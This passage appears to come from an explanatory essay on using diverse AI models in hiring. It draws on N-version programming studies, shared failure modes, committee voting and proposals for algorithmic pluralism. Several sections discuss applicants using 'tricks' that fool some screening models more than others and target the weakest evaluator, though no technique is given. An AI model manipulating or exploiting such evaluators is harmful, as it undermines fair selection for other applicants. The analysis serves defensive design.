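Engineers have also tried to make software reliable by writing several versions of a program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. This works best if programmers working separately make different mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this by having 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-launch program from the same specification, without talking to each other. Across a million test cases, the individual programs were extremely reliable, but several failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

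Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They varied the model, the coding tool and the programming language, and 48 programs passed a screening of 200 tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

Many of the failures had the same cause. Two parts of the specification required the smallest circle containing three points, but many programs calculated the circle passing through all three, which can be larger. Programs written with different tools often failed on exactly the same inputs. The original specification was also ambiguous about how to compare some angles, which caused more shared failures.

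Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues combined the programs into every possible group of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the share with no failures rose from 56% to 68%. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times.

Much of the fall in the average came from outvoting that one very bad program. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each, so discarding that program would have achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement. Groups still failed up to 419 times because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three members share.

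A committee of different models is therefore likely to be better at catching a mistake peculiar to one model than one they all share. If the hiring criteria include "leadership" without defining it, three very different models may all score the same empty phrases highly. Clearer criteria could fix that for all three.

### Repairs and the weakest evaluator

Running the extra models is often the smallest cost of using several. At one cent per reading, having three models read 50,000 applications costs $1,500 instead of $500. The employer also has to test three models for exploits, learn how each responds to instructions, and repeat the work whenever a supplier changes one of them. Schneier (2010) makes the same point about operating systems in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*: running two doesn't double a company's costs, because some of the expertise overlaps, but the company loses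 the savings from running only one.

He also doubts that a little diversity achieves much. South American farmers traditionally grew hundreds of varieties of potato, and by that standard "two is little better than one". The objection is fair when each system works separately, as computers on a network mostly do. It applies less to a committee, where a trick has to fool several members. Three models can be much safer than one if their weaknesses are different.

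A committee also gives the employer more time to fix an exploit. If the exploit works on only one of three members, the other two can outvote that member while the employer looks for a fix or a replacement. An employer with a single model has to keep using it, stop hiring, or find human readers at short notice. However, each additional member gives people another model to find a weakness in, and the employer could overlook an exploit that works on one member until it works on a second and changes the final verdict.

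When separate firms use different models, applicants can look for the weakest one. Suppose a trick fools the models at four firms 5% of the time and the model at a fifth firm 40% of the time. The average is 12%, but an applicant who knows the figures will apply to the fifth firm. If all five firms shared a model, the trick would work equally often everywhere, at 5% if they shared one of the better models and 40% if they shared the worst.

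The fifth firm attracts the most cheats, so it has a strong reason to fix its model, but it may not realise that its rivals do better. A single employer can stop cheats from choosing the weakest model by assigning its models at random, but separate firms can't do so without coordinating their hiring.

### Proposals for algorithmic pluralism

Jain and colleagues want governments and employers to encourage what they call algorithmic pluralism, in which no algorithm or group of algorithms severely limits people's access to opportunities. They build on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, the narrow points that people must pass through to get something they value. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities, and if it comes closer to completely excluding those who don't get through.

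The main illustration comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In an imaginary society, warriors get nearly everything worth having, and a contest at age 16 decides who becomes one. Training every child equally would make the contest fairer, but someone with a talent for music would still have no way to succeed. A flaw in the contest would also affect everybody's prospects, since there is no other test.

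Pluralism could mean different model components, criteria, decision processes or decision-makers. Jain and colleagues argue that these differences are valuable only if they give a wider range of people a real chance at opportunities. Five suppliers whose models choose the same applicants would not do this, but a single algorithm could if it rejected only 1% of people and a different 1% each year. They therefore support some randomness where one algorithm dominates or different algorithms give similar results.

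For the United States, they first propose that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against job discrimination, collect data on who gets rejected across a whole sector and how far algorithms are responsible. A single employer may not be alarmed that its model rejects people with gaps in their employment, because it can't see that its competitors' models do the same. If the data showed that every employer was turning away a certain group, regulators could require a way for applicants to explain special circumstances, such as time spent caring for a child.

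Existing rules don't reliably catch this problem. Under the commission's four-fifths guideline, an employer may be at legal risk if its selection rate for one protected group, such as a race or sex, is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. People with employment gaps aren't a protected group, and the test applies to each employer separately.

Jain and colleagues also suggest that the Federal Trade Commission could intervene when direct competitors use the same hiring algorithm. They cite lawsuits alleging that landlords used RealPage's software to fix rents. The comparison is loose, since employers may choose the same hiring model simply because it is cheap or accurate. An antitrust case over hiring would probably need evidence that the shared model reduced competition for workers.

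Even without new rules, employers could give more weight to skills that matter to their own work, add aims such as hiring local people, or sometimes interview candidates the model is uncertain about. Jain and colleagues think employers have a commercial reason to do this, because firms that all rank applicants the same way compete for the same few people.

This kind of pluralism protects good applicants from being shut out, but it also helps weak candidates, who need to fool only one firm. Three independent firms have the same effect as accepting anyone approved by any of three models, a rule that let in 48.8% of weak candidates who used an untested trick. A regulator that wants more routes into work would need to decide how much extra gaming to accept, or encourage each firm to use its own committee of models. If all the models' errors were independent, three firms that each used a three-model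 majority vote would all reject a good candidate about 0.002% of the time, and the trick would succeed at one or more of them 28% of the time.
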